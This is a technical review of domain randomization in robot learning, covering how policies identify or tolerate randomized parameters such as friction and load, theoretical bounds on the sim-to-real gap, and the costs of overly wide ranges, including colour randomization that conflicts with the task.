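The memoryless policy did surprisingly well given the fiftyfold range of friction it faced. Its inputs included the puck's position and speed, so it could push again after a miss, and it often succeeded without identifying the friction. On the real arm, it did worse than the LSTM, but the difference could be chance, since a gap this large would turn up about one time in six if the two were equally good. The simulated difference is smaller but is based on four trained networks of each type.

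Peng and colleagues also stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which made it more slippery. The LSTM policy succeeded 91% of the time, about the same as before. It could have done this either by identifying the new friction or by tolerating it without identifying it.

### Giving identification its own network

An LSTM mixes whatever the robot has inferred with everything else in its memory. *Preparing for the Unknown* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2017) uses two networks instead.

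1. They trained a "universal policy" in simulation that received the true parameter values, such as friction, as an extra input.
2. They trained another network to predict those values from the last three states and actions.
3. They ran the policy on the predicted values and retrained the predictor on the results, three to five times over. Without this step the pair did badly, because one wrong prediction led to odd movements that the predictor had never seen.

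One test by Yu and colleagues comes close to settling the question for a single parameter. A one-legged hopper crossed a track with friction of 0.9, except between 20 and 30 m, where the friction was different. With the predictor supplying the friction value, the hopper did about as well as when it received the true value, and sometimes better. It did worse when they fixed the input at 0.9 throughout, so that the input no longer reflected the change in the ground. The policy and track were the same each time, so the difference must come from the friction value the policy received. All of their tests were in simulation, with at most four unknown parameters at a time.

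*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), short for rapid motor adaptation, applied the idea to a real four-legged robot, the 12 kg Unitree A1. In simulation, an encoder network compresses 17 numbers describing the robot's situation (the load and its position, the strength of each of 12 motors, friction and terrain height) into eight, and the walking policy learns with those eight as an input. An adaptation module then learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of movement, which works because a leg that carries a load or slips on oil doesn't move quite as commanded. On the robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate 10 times a second.

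They compared this in simulation with several alternatives, using three trained policies and 1,000 episodes per policy.

| What the policy receives about its situation | Success |
|---|---|
| The true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| Eight numbers estimated from recent movement | 73.5% |
| Nothing (ordinary domain randomization) | 62.4% |
| Estimates of all 17 original parameters | 56.5% |

Estimating every parameter worked worse than estimating none. Different parameters can have the same effect on how the robot moves, so the module often can't tell them apart, and errors in estimates the policy didn't need may still have made it perform worse. The eight-number code avoids this because it is trained to represent differences that should change the policy's actions. If two combinations of load and motor strength require the same gait, they can share a code. A robot trained this way identifies the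 differences that matter for walking and ignores the rest.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the policy with the adaptation module switched off, and success fell to 52.1%. The policy had learned to rely on the module's output, so this drop is a poor measure of what identification contributes. A comparison with ordinary domain randomization is fairer, and it shows a benefit of 11 percentage points.

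The real A1, with its feet wrapped in plastic, crossed an oily sheet in 90% of runs. In the plotted run, two of the eight numbers in the estimate shifted when the feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the robot walked on. The estimate clearly responded to the oil, but it is less clear from a single plot whether the robot needed that response to stay up.

### Humanoids, hands and a narrow beam

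He and Xu trace the same idea forward to the humanoid Digit, which walked outdoors using a transformer (the type of network used in language models) that takes its recent observations and actions as input. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) had already applied Kumar's method to two-legged robots, with about two seconds of history instead of half a second. The review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) calls methods that estimate physical parameters "explicit" and those that learn their own code "implicit".

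Policies now routinely use history. *DAMP* (2026), a humanoid controller for stairs and slopes, reports that removing history in simulation hurt both stability and performance. *DexHOT* (2026) trains a hand controller with a 1,024-unit LSTM while randomizing object mass, size and friction. The LSTM's memory allows the controller to identify an object, but the architecture alone doesn't show what the memory stores.

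Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026), in *LOAD*, trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to walk along narrow beams under an unknown load. In each training episode, the robot carried zero to eight 1 kg items in a basket on its back. One memory network learned to estimate how the load had changed the body's mass, balance and inertia. A second could encode whatever helped the robot walk in six numbers. Policies with both networks outperformed those with only one, and the real robot crossed a 10 cm beam with 6 kg on one side.

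In their most useful result for this question, the six free numbers still helped when the policy received the true mass, balance and inertia, so the memory must have done something besides identify the load. If a policy improves when memory is added, that alone is weak evidence that it identifies any particular parameter.

Explicit estimates helped Ren's robot but hurt Kumar's, perhaps because the two estimated different kinds of parameters. Ren and colleagues estimated the properties of one body, which stayed the same for a whole episode and matter a great deal on a beam. Kumar's 17 parameters included a separate strength for each motor and kept changing as the robot walked.

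*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) criticizes implicit codes, arguing that under severe disturbances, networks that rely on them fail to recover the underlying physics, so the robot reacts late instead of anticipating. The paper makes this argument while introducing a rival method, and Kumar's results suggest that a robot can do well without fully recovering the physics.

### Why the best policy needs its history

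The experiments show what particular networks learned, while Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, ask what the best possible policy would do. They model the simulator as a set of M worlds, one of which is the real one, though nobody knows which. Each episode takes place in a single world, drawn at the start and kept for all H steps. The policy receives the current state of that world but is not told which world it is. In this model, domain randomization returns the policy with the highest average reward over the M worlds, and that policy may use all its observations so far. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) starts from the same definition.

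The sim-to-real gap is the regret of this policy π in the real world:

Gap(π) = V*(real) − V(π, real),

where V* is the highest total reward anyone could earn there. Chen and colleagues limit the gap with a neat comparison.

1. Construct a policy that tries informative actions, rules out the worlds that don't fit what happens, and then acts as well as possible in the world that remains. Suppose it never loses more than C in any world.
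2. Its losses over all M worlds add up to at most M·C.
3. The domain randomization policy has the highest average reward, so its losses add up to no more than that.
4. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real world is also at most M·C.

If any two worlds behave clearly differently in at least one situation, the policy can tell them apart quickly, and the gap grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H. If some worlds are nearly identical, the policy may never tell them apart, but the gap still stays below a constant times

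D·√(M³·H·log(MH)).

D is a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Because the bound grows roughly with √H, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can guarantee slower growth than √H in general.

A memoryless policy has no such guarantee. Suppose the puck robot gets 100 single pushes on one table, with friction of either 0.2 or 0.4, and someone returns the puck after each push. Without memory, its best push is always 0.24, and if the friction is 0.4, its squared error adds up to 16 over the 100 pushes. With memory, it makes the same squared error of 0.16 on the first push, then infers the friction and makes no error on the other 99.

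The theorem relies on two favorable assumptions. The first is that the real world is one of the M worlds or, for continuous ranges, close to worlds that training has a reasonable chance of drawing. The second is that the robot can recover from any mistake, which is what a finite D means. If it can't recover, as when a humanoid falls down the stairs on its first test step, the loss can grow in proportion to H.

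The bound is also very loose. With ten worlds, a D of ten steps and the unknown constant set to 1, it exceeds the largest possible loss until about 1.7 million steps, or more than four and a half hours at 100 actions a second. The theory explains why a history-dependent policy should try to identify its world, but it gives no useful estimate of how well a robot will do on a ten-second walk.

### What the same range asks for

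Policies learn to ignore some randomized parameters and identify others. The best response depends on the policy's memory, what it observes, and how long a parameter keeps the same value.

| Situation | Best response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter has no bearing on the right action | Ignore it | The puck's colour |
| The policy receives the value as an input | Act on it directly | The target in Peng's task |
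| The value is hidden but lasts, and the policy has memory | Identify it, if that improves the action enough | Cube size for OpenAI's hand |
| The value is hidden and the policy is memoryless | Mostly tolerate it | Friction for Peng's memoryless arm |
| The value is hidden and changes at every step | Tolerate it | Sensor noise |

The fourth row includes "mostly" because a single observation can reveal a parameter. A heavy load makes a joint sag below the angle the policy commanded, so a policy that receives both the joint angle and its own last command can partly infer the load without any other memory.

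Whether a policy identifies a parameter or learns to tolerate it depends partly on how long each value lasts. Kumar's simulator redrew the robot's conditions, including friction, every 2.5 seconds on average in training and every second in the tests. That gave a module that reads half a second of movement just enough time to be useful. If the simulator had redrawn friction every tenth of a second, the same range would have trained the robot to tolerate it rather than identify it.

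In Peng's robot arm experiments, the extra delay before each new action was random at every step, but its average, between 1 and 8 ms, stayed fixed for the episode. A policy with memory could identify the average delay but still had to tolerate not knowing the next one. Training with varying delays mattered on the real arm, where a policy trained without them succeeded in only 5 of 17 attempts.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

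A probe can find information that the policy never uses, and wiping the policy's memory removes all the information in it at once. An engineer could swap memories between simulated runs to find out whether a policy ignores, tolerates or identifies friction.

1. Run the policy in two worlds that differ only in friction, long enough for its memory to settle.
2. Copy the memory from the slippery world into the rough one, leaving the robot, the object and the friction as they are.
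3. As a control, swap memories between two runs with the same friction, since a memory also holds things like the last grip.
4. Compare the robot's actions and its success over the next few seconds.
5. Train a second policy that receives the true friction, and see whether it does better than the first.

If the memory from the slippery world changes the robot's actions and lowers its success, and the control swap doesn't, the policy was identifying friction and relying on the result. If both swaps have the same effect, the policy wasn't using any memory of friction, and step 5 shows how much performance it loses as a result. If access to the true friction brings no improvement, the first policy was ignoring friction at no loss. If it brings a clear improvement, the first policy was only tolerating friction. A memoryless policy has nothing to swap, so the engineer would go straight to step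 5 and also check whether the policy's current observation reveals the friction.

Of these experiments, Yu's hopper with its friction input fixed at 0.9 comes closest to this. The full version would be easy to try with rapid motor adaptation, because its eight numbers are separate from the rest of the network and an engineer can overwrite them.

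## What a wider range costs

A policy that can only tolerate variation in a parameter becomes less accurate as the range grows, as with the puck robot and its single push. A wider range may also lengthen training, make the finished policy more cautious than the robot requires, or prevent the policy from ever learning the task.

Supporters of very wide ranges expect the main drawback to be longer training. They accept that a policy may learn nothing if its ranges start out wide, which is why OpenAI widened them gradually. Engineers who measure first expect a cautious policy, however long it trains. Those who search for hard settings blame slow training on sampling the range evenly, although training for the worst case makes a policy even more cautious. On the causal view, widening the friction range should reduce final performance, but widening the colour range should not. Written operating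 conditions don't predict these effects, but they do set how much performance loss is acceptable.

The sharpest disagreement is therefore about a fully trained policy on an ordinary robot, one near the middle of the ranges.

### Linear quadratic control

Theorists have worked out the cost of width for linear quadratic control, a textbook problem in which the next state depends linearly on the current state x and the action u:

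x′ = A·x + B·u + noise.

The controller sets u = K·x, and its cost is the long-run average of squared deviation plus squared effort. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) considers an engineer who doesn't know A and B. The engineer runs N experiments on the real system, estimates A and B from the data, and calculates a region of plausible values around the estimate. The engineer can then choose K in three ways. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Robust control minimizes the largest shortfall anywhere in the region. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a distribution centred on the estimate.

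They prove that, with high probability, the randomized controller's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most

8·tr(H·F⁻¹)/N + 2·tr(V·H),

plus smaller terms. F measures how much one experiment reveals about the parameters, H measures how quickly the cost rises when a controller is designed for the wrong ones, V is the variance of the training distribution, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first part shrinks as data accumulate. The second part is the price of width, and it shrinks only if the engineer narrows the range.

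Fujinami and colleagues recommend sampling evenly from the region of plausible values. The region's width falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments. Variance is proportional to width squared, so both parts of the bound then fall as 1/N, the best rate any method can achieve. An engineer who keeps a fixed range of ±20% as the measurements improve loses this guarantee.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming linear dynamics. As recordings accumulate, the width of the fitted distribution shrinks to zero around the true parameters. This requires that some simulator setting reproduces the robot exactly and that the recordings are sufficient to distinguish that setting from the others.

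Both results support measuring first, but they leave out a major reason for using wide ranges, which is robustness to a wrong model. Fujinami and colleagues assume that the real system has the same form as the model, though they point out that this robustness is a key explanation for randomization's success in robotics. Their bound is lowest at zero variance, so it doesn't show that width helps, but they keep some width in the hope that it will offer protection when data are scarce. In 500 simulated repetitions on a system with three state variables, randomization stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence and later improved at the same rate.

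### One unstable number

Their smallest example shows both the benefit and the drawback of a wider range. A single number x grows by 5% per step unless the controller pushes it back, so x′ = 1.05·x + u + noise, where u is the controller's push. The cost function weights squared effort 1,000 times as heavily as squared deviation. If the engineer estimates the growth factor at 1.01, the best controller for that estimate subtracts about 4.2% of x at each step. The real system would still grow by 0.8% per step, without bound. Randomizing the factor between 0.96 and 1.06 would have prevented this, because a controller that allows unbounded growth anywhere in the range has an infinite average cost.

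Now suppose the engineer centres the range correctly, at 1.05, and varies only its width. For each range, the table gives the controller with the lowest average cost and that controller's cost on the real system.

| Growth factor in training | Share of x subtracted at each step | Cost at the true factor, 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1.05 | 11% | 112 |
| 1.00 to 1.10 | 14% | 120 |
| 0.95 to 1.15 | 20% | 145 |
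| 0.75 to 1.35 | 42% | 295 |
| 0.30 to 1.80 | 88% | 795 |

A modest range raises the control cost by 7% here, and the widest range multiplies it by seven. Further training would not help, because these are already the best controllers of their kind. A controller with memory could do better by estimating the growth factor from how x responds.

### Where caution comes from

Training produces a cautious policy only when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Suppose an arm has to hold a load of 1 to 3 kg, cannot sense the weight, and is penalized by the squared error in its force. The best force is 19.6 newtons, which is too much for light loads and too little for heavy ones but exactly right for an ordinary 2 kg load. If too little force drops the load and too much only lifts it early, training produces a larger force, and the arm then pulls too hard on an ordinary load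 as well. The unstable number has the same asymmetry, because pushing too little lets it diverge and pushing too much only wastes effort.

The arm also shows why the cost differs between parameters. Write u*(ξ) for the best action when the parameter is ξ, and suppose the penalty is c·(u − u*(ξ))². A policy that must choose one action for the whole range does best with the average of u*, and its average penalty is about

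c·s²·w²/12,

where w is the width of the range and s is how much the best action changes per unit of the parameter. For the load, s is 9.8 newtons per kilogram, so a range 2 kg wide gives a typical error of 5.7 newtons. For the load's colour, s is zero and so is the penalty, at any width.

With sensing, the error depends on the uncertainty that remains after measurement rather than on the width of the range. If a wrist sensor gives the mass to within about 0.05 kg, the typical error is 0.5 newtons whether the loads range from 1 to 3 kg or from 1 to 10 kg.

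For a true nuisance, the only drawback of a wider range is then that it takes more training. Garcia, Strudel and colleagues, in *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, studied this with a network that locates cubes relative to a robot's gripper. They varied the ranges for textures, lighting, camera and object colour separately, then combined the best choices. The average error fell from 7.55 cm to 0.95 cm with 20,000 synthetic images, and to 0.48 cm with 100,000. The extra images removed about half of the remaining error, so at least that much was due to too little training rather than a permanent effect of the wider ranges. Texture and object colour made the most difference. The chosen ranges also worked for policies on seven manipulation tasks.

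The same range of camera positions can greatly reduce accuracy with one camera mounting and barely affect it with another. If the camera moves by a centimetre and nothing in the image reveals the shift, the network's estimate of the cube's position may be off by a similar amount. But if the gripper is in view, the network can use it as a reference.

### How much caution shows up in experiments

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that very wide ranges can make a policy conservative even on the nominal robot. It recommends testing on both that robot and settings held out from training, which few experiments do.

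In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained two policies in the Gazebo simulator to balance an inverted pendulum on a quadcopter. They trained one with fixed parameters and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times varied by 10% either way and redrawn every ten episodes. The policy trained with randomized parameters earned less reward during training, 398 per episode against 428. On 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters, it earned 643 and the fixed-parameter policy earned 440.

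The 46% gain in the test is far too large to come from a lucky draw of episodes. The 7% loss in training is much weaker evidence. The two policies trained under different conditions, so the randomized one may have faced harder episodes. The loss could also come from the choice of random seed, since five training runs on an easier hovering task that differed only in their seed had final scores with a standard deviation of 7% of the mean. Haridevan and colleagues describe the randomized policy as learning more conservatively, but they don't report testing both policies at the nominal settings, where caution would show. They also tried only one width, 10%, which is narrow for most projects.

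Caution is easier to see in a planner that simulates possible actions before each move. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) describes a planner that pushes a T-shaped block. The planner simulates each candidate plan in several randomized worlds and ranks the plans by their worst, average or best result. Over 20 simulations per setting, ranking by the worst result generally performed worst, and its performance declined as the number of worlds grew. Ranking by the best result performed best or nearly best, particularly with about 16 worlds.

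This is surprising because pessimism should protect against a faulty model. The paper suggests that randomization also changes which plans look promising. A plan that works in only one of the worlds can lead the planner out of a dead end, but a pessimistic ranking discards it. The planner also replans after every move, so it can usually correct an optimistic mistake.

Training on a wide range of tasks can have a similar drawback. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) found that training on general terrain with random speed commands taught their two-wheeled robot more skills than it needed and gave it too little practice at racing. They switched to one-way simulated trails with 1,000 varied sections. On a real trail, the robot was 2.3 times as fast as an earlier version steered by a person. The new robot also navigates for itself and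 sees the path, so the speedup can't be attributed to the narrower training alone.

### When the policy learns nothing

Sometimes no suitable policy exists for the whole range. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which x′ = a·x + u and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, the magnitude of x grows by 10% per step in both systems, and in the second x also changes sign each step. No memoryless linear controller can stabilize both, because any feedback gain that shrinks x in one system makes it grow faster in the other.

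One step of memory solves the problem. Over two steps, both systems multiply x by 1.21, since 1.1² and (−1.1)² are equal. Subtracting 0.21 times the previous value of x therefore works for both, and the controller doesn't need to identify which system it is in.

The uncertainty can instead be about the direction of the push, as with a motor that may be wired backwards. For x′ = x + b·u with b either 1.1 or −1.1, Fujinami and colleagues state that no linear controller works, with or without memory. A nonlinear policy might make a small test push and measure which way x moves.

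In other cases a good policy exists, but training has to find it. One method starts with a controller that has no memory and adds one past state each time progress stalls. On ten simulated pendulums, with masses and lengths drawn from 0.5 to 5, the cost began to fall substantially only once the controller used the current state and the four before it.

Existing proofs guarantee that training succeeds only for very similar systems. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient-based training finds the best memoryless controller for a sample of systems if they are similar enough. For the unstable example above, the proof's condition allows a range about 10⁻¹⁷ wide, smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers in ordinary computer arithmetic. This is a weakness of the proof and doesn't mean that training fails over wider ranges.

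*On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) extended the guarantee to training that draws new systems at every step, as robot training usually does. With the same amount of computation, this also produced better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed sample. The proof has a similarly strict limit on width. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) assumes that one controller can stabilize every system. None of these results shows what happens as a range becomes too wide.

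In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained policies to move a cart along a rail so that it swings a hanging pole upright. Each policy trained for three million steps. The simulation columns show the number of successful swing-ups out of 100, without noise and with severe noise.

| Randomized parameters | Range | No noise | Severe noise | Real cart |
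|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (two policies) | – | 100, 100 | 83, 82 | Failed |
| Three motor parameters | Grew to ±5% | 100 | 100 | Worked |
| The same three and hinge damping | Grew to ±10% | 100 | 88 | Failed |
| The same three and hinge damping | ±10% from the start | 0 | 0 | Failed |
| All physical parameters | Grew to ±10% | 100 | 88 | Failed |
| All physical parameters | ±10% from the start | 100 | 0 | Failed |

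The only policy that worked on the real cart had the narrowest ranges of any trained with randomization. Growing the ranges during training also helped in simulation, as it did for OpenAI. But the randomized parameters, the width of their ranges and the length of the growing phase all changed between experiments, so we can't tell from the table which one mattered. Chance must also have played a part, because with ranges of 10% from the start, varying four parameters led to complete failure even without noise, whereas varying all of them did not. Xu and Tran treat the results as evidence from a limited set of trials.

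The failure would not have been visible in the training score. The policy that never raised the pole averaged −915 in tests without noise, better than the −1,329 of the policy trained on the same four parameters with growing ranges.

### A trial that could settle the dispute

Width needs a real-robot trial of its own, with everything else held equal.

1. Measure the robot, and centre every range on the measured value.
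2. Train policies with no randomization and with ranges of half, one, two and four times the measured uncertainty. Grow the ranges gradually in every case.
3. Compare the policies after equal training, then continue each until its score levels off. The first comparison includes the cost in time, and the second shows what loss remains.
4. Train several networks for each width, with and without memory.
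5. Test them on the unmodified robot and on altered versions, for example with added weight. Alternate between widths, so that wear affects them all equally.

If supporters of wide ranges are right, fully trained policies with memory should do as well on the unmodified robot when the training range is four times the measured uncertainty as when it equals the measured uncertainty. Supporters of measurement expect performance to peak near the measured uncertainty and fall as the range widens further. Repeating the trial for colour alone and friction alone would test the causal view, under which a wider colour range should cause no lasting loss.

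The team would need about 290 attempts per width to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 80%. Five widths would take 1,450 attempts, or about 24 hours of robot time at a minute each. Variation between trained networks adds uncertainty that more attempts per network can't remove. If the success rates of networks trained on the same ranges have a standard deviation of seven percentage points, testing five networks per width leaves a standard error of 4.4 points in the difference between two widths.

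None of the experiments above meets these conditions. The box-pushing experiment came closer, with real trials of several policies per method, but the only fixed ranges it tested were zero and full width. Such careful trials seem to be rare. He and Xu graded 185 claims, 43 of which concerned transfer from simulation to reality. In 34 of those 43, the comparison isolated the method in question, but only three of the 34 also reported a measure of spread.

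Those grades cover every kind of transfer from simulation, and one person did the main coding. The survey gives no count of experiments that varied only the range width. But if so few papers report the spread for a main claim, well-repeated trials of a single design choice are probably even rarer.

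## How to tell a nuisance from a variable the task depends on

Randomizing colour over a wide range reduces a policy's accuracy only if the task depends on colour. Designers can make a specification error by randomizing a variable that the right action depends on and either hiding it from the policy or leaving the reward unchanged. Sometimes the hardware forces them to hide it, as when a robot can't sense friction before its only push. Hiding it is a mistake when the real robot could have used the information and training taught it not to.

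Mozifian and colleagues describe a case in which a robot arm has to reach a red goal, and the program that edits its camera images changes the goal's colour. The reward still depends on reaching the same goal, but the image no longer matches that goal. In their experiments, they did not change the colours of the arm or the target.

### Sorting blocks by colour

Suppose a robot has to put red blocks in the left bin and yellow blocks in the right one. On the colour circle, red is at 0° and yellow at 60°. A program shifts each block's hue by a random amount of up to δ degrees either way before the policy sees it, but the reward still depends on the original colour.

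Up to a δ of 30°, the two colours never overlap and the policy can sort perfectly. Beyond that, some blocks could be either colour, and even the best policy puts a share of

(2δ − 60) / 4δ

in the wrong bin (for δ up to 150°). That is 17% at 45° and 25% at 60°. At 180° every hue is equally likely for both kinds of block, so the robot can only guess. A small hue shift is therefore a nuisance in this task, and a large one destroys the goal.

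The effect also depends on what the program recolours and which colour the reward uses. If the program shifts the colours of the whole image, the policy may be able to work out the shift from the bins or its own arm, provided their true colours never change. If the simulator repaints the block and the reward uses the new colour, the robot gets more practice at sorting. The error arises when only the block changes colour and the reward still uses the old one.

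OpenAI's robot hand had a similar problem because the system had to distinguish the faces of a block or a Rubik's cube by colour in camera images. *ORRB* (Chociej, Welinder and Weng, 2019) describes the program that rendered the training images. The team used one of the program's tools to give the hand and the background any tint, and another to keep the block's colours close to measured values. In the 2018 project, the hue of the block's faces varied by only 1% either way, and their saturation and brightness by 15%.

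If the 1% refers to the colour circle, it is 3.6°. Pure red and pure orange, both found on a Rubik's cube, are 30° apart, so their ranges would start to overlap if each hue could vary by 15° in either direction. For the cube, the team again varied the colours around fixed hues but used ADR to set the size of the variation. ADR widens a range only while the network's estimates stay accurate, so a hue range should have stopped growing once it made stickers hard to tell apart. The team also shifted all the colours in an image together, which keeps the stickers distinct.

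### A cue that is usually right

The example of the lab with a blue and a white table showed that a variable with no effect on the task can still indicate one that matters. Most real cues are less reliable. A glossy table, for example, is often but not always slippery.

Suppose half of all tables have a friction of 0.2 and the other half 0.4. The slippery ones are usually glossy and the rough ones usually matt, so a robot that judges friction by gloss is right 90% of the time. If the simulator reproduces this link, the best single push is 0.205 on a glossy table and 0.338 on a matt one. If it samples gloss independently of friction, the best push is again 0.24 on both. The results table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for a puck that should stop at 1 m.

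| Gloss in training | Error where gloss is right 90% of the time | Error where gloss reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of friction | 0.32 m | 0.32 m |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.22 m | 0.43 m |

A policy that uses gloss and one that ignores it perform equally well when gloss is a correct cue about 75% of the time. Above that rate, randomizing gloss independently makes the robot perform worse, while below it the robot does better ignoring gloss. A designer who routinely randomizes every texture in effect assumes that no texture is reliable enough to use as a cue.

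### Small boxes that weigh too much

Size and mass are usually correlated, and drawing them independently removes the correlation. Suppose a robot has to lift cubes with sides of 10 to 20 cm, made of a material half as dense as water. The cubes weigh between 0.5 and 4 kg. Both ranges are correct, but if the simulator draws from them independently, it can produce a 10 cm cube of 4 kg, which is denser than aluminium, or a 20 cm cube of 0.5 kg, which is much less dense than cork.

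If the simulator draws a cube's size and mass independently, the policy can see the size but learns that it does not predict weight. If the policy has to choose its lifting force in advance, the best it can do is aim for the average weight, with a typical error of 9.9 newtons. If the simulator instead draws the size and a density that varies by 10% either way, and calculates the mass from them, the typical error falls to 1.2 newtons.

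OpenAI's cube may have had the same problem, since the team listed size and mass as separate randomizations. If the simulator drew them independently from the ranges that ADR reached, the densest possible cube was more than ten times as dense as the least dense. This probably did little harm, because the hand controller's memory held little information about the cube's mass.

*ProcTHOR* (2022), a generator of simulated homes, avoids some of these mismatches. It randomizes object materials in 80% of training episodes, but only within similar classes, so an apple never gets the material of an orange. Vases, statues and bottles can be any solid colour because they still look natural. Someone had to decide which changes were acceptable for each class, which is slow when there are many objects.

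### The same edit in different games

Video games make it easy to compare image edits across many tasks. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) used Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. They trained policies on 200 levels of each game and tested them on the full range of levels, with ten training runs per method. One method, Rand-FM, passes images through a layer of random weights, which scrambles colours and textures.

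| Game | Test score, ordinary training | Test score, Rand-FM |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Maze | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Chaser | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| StarPilot | 24.7 | 8.8 |

Other results by Raileanu and colleagues make it doubtful that colour is a nuisance in the first two games and a task variable in the last two. Their own method, DrAC, did about as well as ordinary training or better on both Chaser and StarPilot when they used it with random recolouring and greyscale images. Colour is still plausibly a task variable in Chaser, since its enemies are sometimes dangerous and sometimes edible, and the player has to see which.

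DrAC differs in how the edited image enters training. The usual approach puts it straight into the formula that updates the policy, although the policy chose its action after seeing the unedited image, and this distorts the update. DrAC learns to play from unedited images and adds a penalty for responding differently to the edited one:

α·[KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|f(s))) + (V(s) − V(f(s)))²].

Here s is the image, f(s) is the edited image, π gives the probability of each action, and V is the policy's estimate of its future reward. The penalty's weight α is only 0.1, so a policy can still use colour if that earns enough reward. A designer who is unsure whether something is a nuisance may therefore do less damage with a soft penalty than by randomizing it in every image.

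The choice of edit still matters a lot. If ordinary training's average test score is set to 100%, DrAC scored 103% when it picked an edit at random for each update, 133% when it always cropped the image, and 140% when an algorithm chose edits based on the policy's recent scores. Raileanu and colleagues warn that intuition about which edit to use can be misleading. The games Ninja and Jumper look alike, but mild colour changes worked best for one and random recolouring for the other.

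Other researchers found similar differences between tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), random cropping raised the score on BigFish by 55.8%, but on a modified CoinRun, colour edits helped more than cropping. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sorts the Procgen games by hand according to how much colour matters, and leaves out random colours in games where an object's colour has an important meaning.

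### Models that ignore too much

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines a change to an image as a nuisance if an ideal judge, such as a person, would still give the same answer, and as semantic if the judge would give a different one. An image classifier can fail by changing its answer after a nuisance change or by keeping it after a semantic one.

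To look for changes that a classifier misses, researchers built one that can run backwards, from its internal code to an image. They kept the part of one picture's code that determines the scores for 1,000 classes and replaced the rest with a second picture's. Each resulting image looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. An ordinary network failed in nearly the same way.

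They attribute this to the standard training objective, which does not reward a network for using more features than it needs to classify the training images. Randomization played no part. So if a robot fails to respond to something important, the designer can't assume that a training range caused it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied what happens when a model is made too invariant in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They took a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed to stay correct on 87% of the test images even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the full brightness range, assuming the correct answer stayed the same.

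Tramèr and colleagues stayed within that limit while altering 100 images by hand, until people read 88% of them as something else. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the altered images, which is no better than chance. An automated method changed the meaning of 37% of the images, and the classifier agreed with people on 60%. In both cases, the share of images on which it agreed with people was about the same as the share that had kept their meaning, as one would expect from a model that never changes its answer.

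Requiring the same answer across a 40% change in brightness is like shifting the blocks' hue by 60° and still rewarding the robot for the original colour. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that no general measure of distance solves the problem. If a measure always put images with the same right answer closer together than images with different ones, it could be used to classify every image. By the same reasoning, a designer can't find a safe width for a colour range without knowing what the colours mean in the task.

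### Robots that follow written instructions

Many recent robots receive their goal in words, so the same colour range can be harmless for one instruction and wrong for another. Baik and Lee gave objects any colour in training, but the instructions for their real-world tasks name only the type of object, as in "put mug in sink". For "put the red mug in the sink", the simulator would have to draw the colours first and then generate an instruction that matches them.

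Editing recorded images is riskier, because the instruction stays the same when the image changes. *RoboBERT* (2025) compared several edits on a policy trained in three simulated environments and tested in a fourth. Random colour changes helped most, "except for tasks where color is essential". The setting for these changes was 0.4. If that is a share of the colour circle, as in common image software, hues could move by up to 144°, enough to turn a red block green. The average improved because colour was irrelevant to most of the tasks, so it could have improved even if performance fell on the few where colour matters.

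*MolmoB0T* (2026) also trains on images with altered colours, and turns some of them grey. Greyscale is probably safer for instructions that name a colour. The missing colour is detectable, so the policy can still learn to use colour in the other images, whereas turning a red mug blue makes the image contradict an instruction that calls the mug red.

*Practice Makes Policies* (2026) reports that policies built on the standard version of the robot model π0.5 did not respond to the difference between "pick up the red block" and "pick up the blue block". The paper suggests that the instruction has too little influence because its roughly 20 text tokens compete with about 512 image tokens for the network's attention. It proposes adding a direct path from the instruction to the part of the network that chooses actions. Too much colour randomization could produce the same failure. The paper's explanation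 is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason to check the network before narrowing the colour range.

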